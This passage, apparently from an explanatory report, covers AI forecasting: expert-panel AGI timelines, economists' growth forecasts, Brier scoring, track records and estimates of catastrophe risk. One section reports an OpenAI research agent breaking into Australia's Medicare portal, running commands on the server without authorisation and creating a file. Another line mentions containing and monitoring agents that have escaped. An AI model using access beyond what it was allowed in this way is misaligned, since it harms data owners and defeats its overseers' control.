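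Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of the institute discussed the criticism with titotal and had corrected the paper by early December 2025. It now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Murphy and Karger still defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute can't score a forecast of the scenario itself but can count panelists' votes. Karger also argued that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say.

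These are good reasons to ask the question, but not to ask it alone. titotal suggests first asking panelists for their own probabilities, which nobody would score, and then asking two questions about the panel that the institute could score. The correction made the sentence accurate but left a much less useful number. Karger pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal agreed that the mistake doesn't invalidate them. The finding that experts expect slower progress than the lab leaders, for example, also rests on forecasts about work, energy and mathematics. But this was one of very few questions about AI progress as a whole, and the one that outsiders were most likely to quote.

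### When the panel expects AGI

The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

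The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

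| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall forecast reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, 2050 is probably several years too early as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

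Readers who see only a summary can easily miss such conditions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 similarly left out nuance in the full report about when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment keeps the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how they appear to compare with AI.

The forecast also depends on when panelists expect their colleagues to agree that AGI has arrived. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045, then another five years of argument before most colleagues accept it. This time, however, the institute asked for a probability and reported one.

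Another Wave 8 question is a better test of the rapid-progress assumption. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours required about 2.4 more doublings. That would take until August 2027 at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, or until March 2027 at the faster pace of 131 days. METR calculated those paces for a 50% success rate, so the comparison is rough, but the median expert evidently expected progress to slow.

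### How the panel has moved

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below it.

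Because the same people answered both times, newcomers to the panel can't explain the changes in their average forecasts:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and nearly caught up with them. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought level 7 was the most likely. By 2026 the largest group (43%) thought level 8 was. Among experts, the share who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

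About 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of those who stayed close to their earlier forecast may have already expected the progress of those nine months, and so had no reason to revise. The institute considers the question too subjective to score, so the answers can't show who was right. They also don't show whether panelists now expect AGI sooner, since a person could raise their forecast after seeing how quickly offices were adopting chatbots, without changing their view of future models.

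Later waves focused on the consequences of different rates of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists thought rapid progress would make a global catastrophe much more likely. The next month, in Wave 10 (June 16 to July 7, 2026), they considered the benefits. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers that survey.

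If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. If progress is rapid, the forecast is 500,000. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Experts expect life satisfaction to barely change in either case. Many panelists doubted that new drugs would save many people in places with poor health systems, and some thought AI would help more by reducing poverty.

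These gaps don't measure the effect of AI alone, because a world where AI advances quickly is probably also one that has avoided a major war and kept investing in science, and those things save lives too.

### What economists expect AI to do to growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, a team led by Karger and Otto Kuusela carried out a separate study of AI's effects on the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) used the same three scenarios and analyzed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were about evenly divided between industry and policy.

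The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts the team contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two belonged to the study's group of well-known economists. The survey's length may have led to more careful forecasts, but the people who made them were probably unusually patient or interested in AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Karger and colleagues call these numbers probabilities, and this time participants did give probabilities, but they were judging which scenario a panel of experts would choose. The figures therefore correspond to the second row of the table based on titotal's example. A participant who distrusted that panel would have given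 a different number for the scenario itself.

Forecasts for the scenarios also varied between samples. In February 2026 the institute gave LEAP a shorter version of the survey, and the median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study. Some participants in the main study had answered months earlier, so the gap may partly reflect news about AI since then.

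Participants then forecast economic growth, first all things considered and then for each scenario. These are the median forecasts for average annual growth in the late 2040s:

| Group | All things considered | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist thinks this would add about one percentage point to growth two decades later, bringing it to the rate seen after the Second World War. Economists mentioned slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same case.

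Even so, the median economist expected that under rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. The experts as a group attributed about half of the fall in the workforce, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to causes such as an aging population.

### Pace or effects

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. In this invented example, Ruth and Sam disagree only about the pace, and Tara and Umar only about the effects:

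| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Sam | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Tara | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Umar | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |

Ruth and Sam would agree if they knew whether progress would be rapid, while Tara and Umar would still disagree. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that real forecasters are mostly like Ruth and Sam, but Karger and colleagues concluded that they are mostly like Tara and Umar.

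To test this, the team combined all the forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of how spread out it is, into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Here Y is growth, and R indicates whether AI progress by 2030 was rapid. The first part is the average spread that remains once R is known. The second is the spread between the average forecasts with and without rapid progress. If views on the pace of AI mattered most, the second part would be large.

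For growth in the late 2040s, the second part made up less than 5% of the variance among economists and AI experts combined. So even if they knew for certain whether AI progress by 2030 would be rapid, nearly all of the spread in their forecasts would remain.

The team also separated each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. About 73% of the variance came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Another 26% came from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

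This is good evidence that a view about AI progress by 2030 doesn't determine a forecast for the economy. It is weaker evidence for Karger and colleagues' claim that experts disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI. Only about a quarter of the disagreement within scenarios concerned the rapid one. The rest concerned the slow and moderate scenarios, which the team merged for this calculation, so disagreement about which of those two would happen was also counted as disagreement within scenarios. The team also capped extreme growth forecasts at 10%, which reduced the influence of the few experts who expect rapid AI progress to cause explosive economic growth.

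The scenarios also stop in 2030. Two economists could agree that AI will be at the moderate level then but disagree about how much it will improve over the following 20 years, and the method would count this as a disagreement about AI's effects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pace of AI also explained only about 5% of the variance in forecasts of growth up to 2030.

But economists also disagree about growth for reasons unrelated to AI, such as birth rates, immigration, trade and wars, and the method includes all of this disagreement in the first part. The team could measure it by asking the same economists what growth would be if AI stayed exactly as it was in 2025.

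## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Some have also expected too much, especially by predicting that AI would soon match people or become a leading concern for voters. The record covers only a few years, so it is a better guide to forecasts for 2028 than to those for 2050.

### Scoring a probability

Someone who gives an event a 60% chance hasn't made a mistake just because it fails to happen. Contests therefore judge forecasters on many probabilities together, often with the *Brier score*:

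Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Suppose Nora and Felix forecast the same ten events. Nora gives each one a 90% chance and Felix gives each one 70%. These are their average scores:

| Events that happen | Nora (90%) | Felix (70%) |
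|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If seven events happen, Nora was overconfident and does no better than someone who answered 50% every time. But on any single event that happens, she scores better than Felix (0.01 against 0.09), because a single success always favors the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, whether or not that confidence was justified.

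The score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who answers p gets an average score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from randomness in the outcome and doesn't depend on the forecast, while the second is zero only when p equals q.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

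| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, both very poor scores. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four results, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate mistakes.

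Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two papers may be comparing different experts, but both report that nearly everyone's forecasts were too low.

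The tournament's experts forecast AI more accurately than its superforecasters because they expected more technological progress, but the same optimism made their climate forecasts less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

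Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The trend rule's performance gives some support to the assumption of rapid progress, which also continues a trend. But most of the questions weren't about AI, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where both rules tend to do well.

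### The AI Digest survey

Forecasters did much better on AI tests in 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had 421 people forecast that year's results. They were hardly typical. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

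| | When the survey opened | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
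| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI calls the forecasts of test scores mostly right. That is fair for research and mathematics, but a little generous for hacking and computer use, where the forecasts were too low by 20 points and 13 points respectively. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, since those would attract scrutiny.

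Many of the forecasters also had the advantage of answering late. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people it ranked answered after OpenAI announced o3, which had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. A rise to about 40% is much easier to foresee from 24% than from 2%.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Customers' spending on AI evidently grew much faster than even these enthusiasts expected, though revenue doesn't measure how much AI had changed their work.

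Forecasts of public concern about AI, by contrast, were too high, probably because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much everyone else does. AI also scored low in the midterm polls that asked voters to pick a single issue.

AI Digest also had people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, though.

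### The expert panel's early results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts are more recent, but two of them already look too low. In late 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

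A reader pointed out in a comment that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so AI as a whole went from three problems to five. The experts' forecasts were still off by years, but a few lucky answers can greatly change the score on such a small test.

The other forecast was for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. That was 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months left in the year. METR has since moved to longer tasks, so its later estimates aren't directly comparable, but the best models can finish week-long tasks, which makes 3.4 hours look far too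 low.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2025 the panel also estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems in 2000, offering $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

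AI settled two of the six open Millennium Prize problems in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that up to 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned the agents all six problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof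 with several checking programs the next day.

The panel's 60% forecast for success by 2040 was not necessarily bad, since an event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, and its Brier score is a respectable 0.16. But AI succeeded before the end of 2027, which the panel had given a 10% chance, and success that early is good evidence that the panel expected too little of AI, at least in mathematics. Suppose someone had thought the panel's forecasts and a bolder set equally credible, and the bolder set gave 40% by 2027 and 90% by 2040. If they learned only that AI had succeeded by 2040, they should put 60% on the bolder set (90 ÷ 150). Since it succeeded before the end of 2027, they should put 80% on it (40 ÷ 50).

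The panel also has an excuse, because the question depends on an announcement from the Clay Institute and not on the mathematics alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication, and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but the proof only came out in September 2026, so the 2027 question should still resolve to "No". The Clay Institute took seven years to make its announcement for the only earlier solution, and a similar delay would make the 2030 answer "No" as well.

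Some of the panel's caution may therefore have been about timing. If so, the 80% in the example is too high. A question on the website Metaculus (2024) also had conditions, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. By June 2026 only 17 people had answered it, and their median date was December 2035.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. He was about right on the date, though a rival solved one first. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, then gave his remark more weight than anything else in the forecast. Dismissing the remark because Hassabis had a commercial interest would have made the forecast worse.

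Other executives' predictions have held up less well. Murphy and colleagues summarize AI lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029. The 2026 predictions were too early, since the year is almost over and the best models still fall short of an employee's standard on real office tasks. The 2029 predictions still have three years to come true.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* made smaller errors in the same direction. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen did well in the AI Digest survey, finishing 41st and 16th, but their worst results came from expecting too much progress on RE-Bench. The AI Futures Project notes that the whole group was about right on tests, so the group's median date of 2030 for human-level AI would "naively" seem on track. This accuracy is weak evidence for that date, because people who expected human-level AI after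 2030 forecast the 2025 results just as well as those who expected it sooner.

### Whose forecasts to trust

Governments often choose their advisers by technical knowledge. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give the example of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. He proposed global measures in 2023, less than two weeks after AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and said that "scientists and experts" had called on the world to act. Fisher and Severini object that this phrase hid deep divisions among the experts. They also argue that whether AI will transform society depends largely on questions that AI research can't settle, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether its growth will accelerate or level off. They want governments to consult philosophers, political theorists and historians of technology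 as well.

Knowing how a model works doesn't tell anyone what the world will be like in 2050, but past forecasts don't suggest that historians would do better. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, was also wrong when he expected in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Disciplines outside AI research are more useful for finding hidden assumptions than for predicting when things will happen.

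Past accuracy is the most obvious alternative, but it doesn't carry over easily from one subject to another. Superforecasters, whose records are mostly on geopolitics, did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament. A record on AI questions is better evidence. Even that may not help with distant dates, because opposite theories can make the same short-range forecasts. Suppose some measure of AI starts at 1. One forecaster thinks it will double every year forever. Another thinks it will follow an S-curve, which starts out almost the same but levels off, in this case at 100:

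| Year | Doubling forever | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After two years, their scores would be almost identical. After ten, their forecasts would differ by a factor of 11.

In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Counting only the most accurate forecasters would therefore hardly change the estimate of the risk. Nobody knows yet whose long-run estimates are right, so short-range skill may still help with long-range questions.

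Independence matters most when outsiders can't check a claim, such as a company's description of a model it hasn't released. It also matters among forecasters, because combining their forecasts adds little accuracy when they all rely on the same assumption. Taking the median of everyone's answers made the tournament's forecasts much more accurate, because people's errors partly cancelled out. The errors cancelled out much less on questions about AI tests, where nearly everyone had guessed too low.

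For a question about the next year or two, a government should start with the recent trend and adjust it using the combined forecast of people with good track records on AI. It has no such track records for forecasts about 2050, so it should prepare for most of the range of informed forecasts, not just the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would at least show whose short-term forecasts deserve more weight.

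The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.98 and 0.83, where lower is better. If he doesn't, both will score below 0.01, and the question will show little difference in accuracy between the two groups.

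## Whether concern about AI risk depends on rapid progress

In mid-2026, the typical expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought a global AI catastrophe this century would be about five times as likely if progress were rapid as if it were slow. Concern about AI risk therefore depends heavily on the pace of progress, but a good deal of it would remain if progress were slow.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

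The panel considered catastrophes in Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. Panelists answered once supposing that progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant, and once supposing that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people. These are the experts' median forecasts:

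| By | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The pace of progress makes the largest relative difference in the near future, with a ratio of more than 12 by 2030 and 5 by the later dates. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to protect people before a larger one.

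Even with slow progress, the median expert attributed to AI roughly 30% of this century's total risk of a catastrophe that size, compared with about two-thirds with rapid progress.

Panelists considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16%. Panelists most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors can become more likely simply because more power companies use AI.

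Losses from cybercrime show a similar pattern. Victims reported nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, so about half of the increase expected with rapid progress would happen even if progress were slow. AI isn't responsible for all of that half, since losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025.

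MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is more alarming. It reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 areas of AI risk to carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years on current trajectories. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the figure is more comparable to the panel's 16% than to its forecasts of mass death. If the 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. They surely overlap, which lowers that probability by an amount that can't be calculated from the separate percentages.

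### How much the chance of rapid progress matters

Few people are certain about the pace of progress. Let *w* be the probability that someone gives to rapid progress by 2030, and suppose that progress will otherwise be slow. Using the panel's figures for 2100, that person's estimate of the risk is:

Risk = 10% × w + 2% × (1 − w) = 2% + 8% × w

| Chance of rapid progress (w) | Risk from slow progress | Risk from rapid progress | Total |
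|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

A person who gives rapid progress no chance would still see a fifth as much risk as a person who is sure of it. Someone who gives it a 25% chance thinks it probably won't happen, but most of their risk estimate comes from the possibility that it will. The scenarios with and without rapid progress contribute equally to the estimate when the chance of rapid progress is one-sixth, or about 17%.

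The 4% is an illustration, not the panel's forecast, because medians from separate questions can't properly be combined this way, and experts who think rapid progress is likely may also consider it unusually dangerous.

The formula also leaves out moderate progress, which economists in the institute's study of growth thought was the most likely. If moderate progress carried a 5% risk, the economists' average probabilities (about 39% for slow progress, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid) would give a total risk of about 4.5%, more than half of it from the moderate scenario.

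Reading the 2% as the risk from today's AI would be a worse mistake, because "slow" describes progress only up to 2030, which leaves seventy years for AI to improve. The risk forecast under slow progress rises 25-fold between 2030 and 2100, presumably because panelists had later, more capable systems in mind. Someone who thought AI had stopped improving for good should probably give a number well below 2%.

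### An agent in the Medicare portal

A person can worry about AI because they are certain it will advance rapidly, because they think there is a modest chance it will, or because existing systems already do harm. The last reason would make sense even if all progress stopped, and an incident in Australia is a good example of such harm.

On June 19, 2026, nine days after Wave 9 closed, an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of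 its public models.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. Poor security may well explain how the agent got in, but making a server run instructions and store a file goes beyond following a link. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologized for access that its models were not authorized to have.

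People also reacted slowly, and a company could make the same mistakes with an agent that never improved. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but it didn't email Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

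The breach did little harm, however, and part of the alarm in Australia probably came from imagining what a more capable agent could do. Someone who expected agents to stay as they are might treat it as another case of poor security on a government website. But an agent with the same abilities could do much more damage in a hospital's computer systems, and such accidents will become more common as more companies use agents, even if the agents don't improve.

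### The argument from a small probability

Most arguments about extinction do depend on future progress, but they don't all require it to be likely. The philosopher Richard Chappell tried to find the least that someone has to believe. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will build superintelligence sooner or later, and nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
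2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI advances without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose control of their future.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which precautions. If there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. In a world of about 8 billion people, that equals an average of 8 million deaths. Someone who is 99% sure that progress will stall can accept all of this.

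Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the essay under its subtitle, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. One thought the evidence for even a 1% chance was too weak. The reader argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade starts out far below 1%, and that current AI gives no reason to raise it because language models can't work out which abilities they lack and efficiently learn them. The reader also noted that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. The first general-purpose digital computer followed about a century later.

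Chappell answered that Lovelace should still have considered rapid progress unusually likely in her own time, even if she was 99% sure that it would soon meet an obstacle. This is a good answer to anyone who treats "probably not" as "no", but it doesn't show that the right probability is 1% rather than 0.01%. Another reader tried to estimate the probability, starting from a guess of a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century. Split evenly, that gives 2.5% per decade, and a fivefold cut for the coming decade still leaves 0.5%.

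The expert panel's Wave 8 forecasts support the argument better. They imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though superintelligence would be harder to achieve. The doubtful reader also wrote before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and before Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research. It now takes a much stronger argument to put the chance far below 1%, although neither achievement shows that a model can find and fill the gaps in its own abilities.

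A different reader objected that small probabilities can't be tested. If the decade passes without AGI, a person who said 2% and a person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right, and their Brier scores will be almost the same. That is true, but the lower estimate is just as untestable, and a government that ignores the risk is relying on it. The same reader asked whether Chappell would also have to take Hinduism seriously, since far more people believe in it than in near-term AGI and the stakes are also very large. This points to a weakness of such arguments, because they could justify acting on any sufficiently frightening story, however unlikely. One reply was that AGI breaks no known law of physics and that leading AI companies are trying to build it. This separates AI from most frightening stories, though it doesn't settle the exact probability.

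Chappell's second step is also open to challenge. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would lead to catastrophe. Its first premise is that such systems would probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful and training may produce them by accident. If this premise is doubtful, so is much of the rest of the argument. But Chappell only needs it to be unclear whether humanity would survive, and gaps in the argument for catastrophe don't show that it would.

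The reader who found the evidence weak also objected that companies, governments and universities already work on AI risk, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This objection would apply even if the 1% figure were right. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to respond. The incidents of 2026 provide part of an answer, since researchers can test ways of containing and monitoring agents on agents that have escaped. It is much less certain that the lessons would carry over to a superintelligence. The amount of existing work may be a reason for a donor to give to something else, but it isn't a reason for a government to stop working on AI risk.

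### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics accept that the risk may be real but think talking about it does damage. In 2023, Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debate handles risk, quotes the editors as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. ICCL made a similar complaint about von der Leyen.

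*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

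If fear of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

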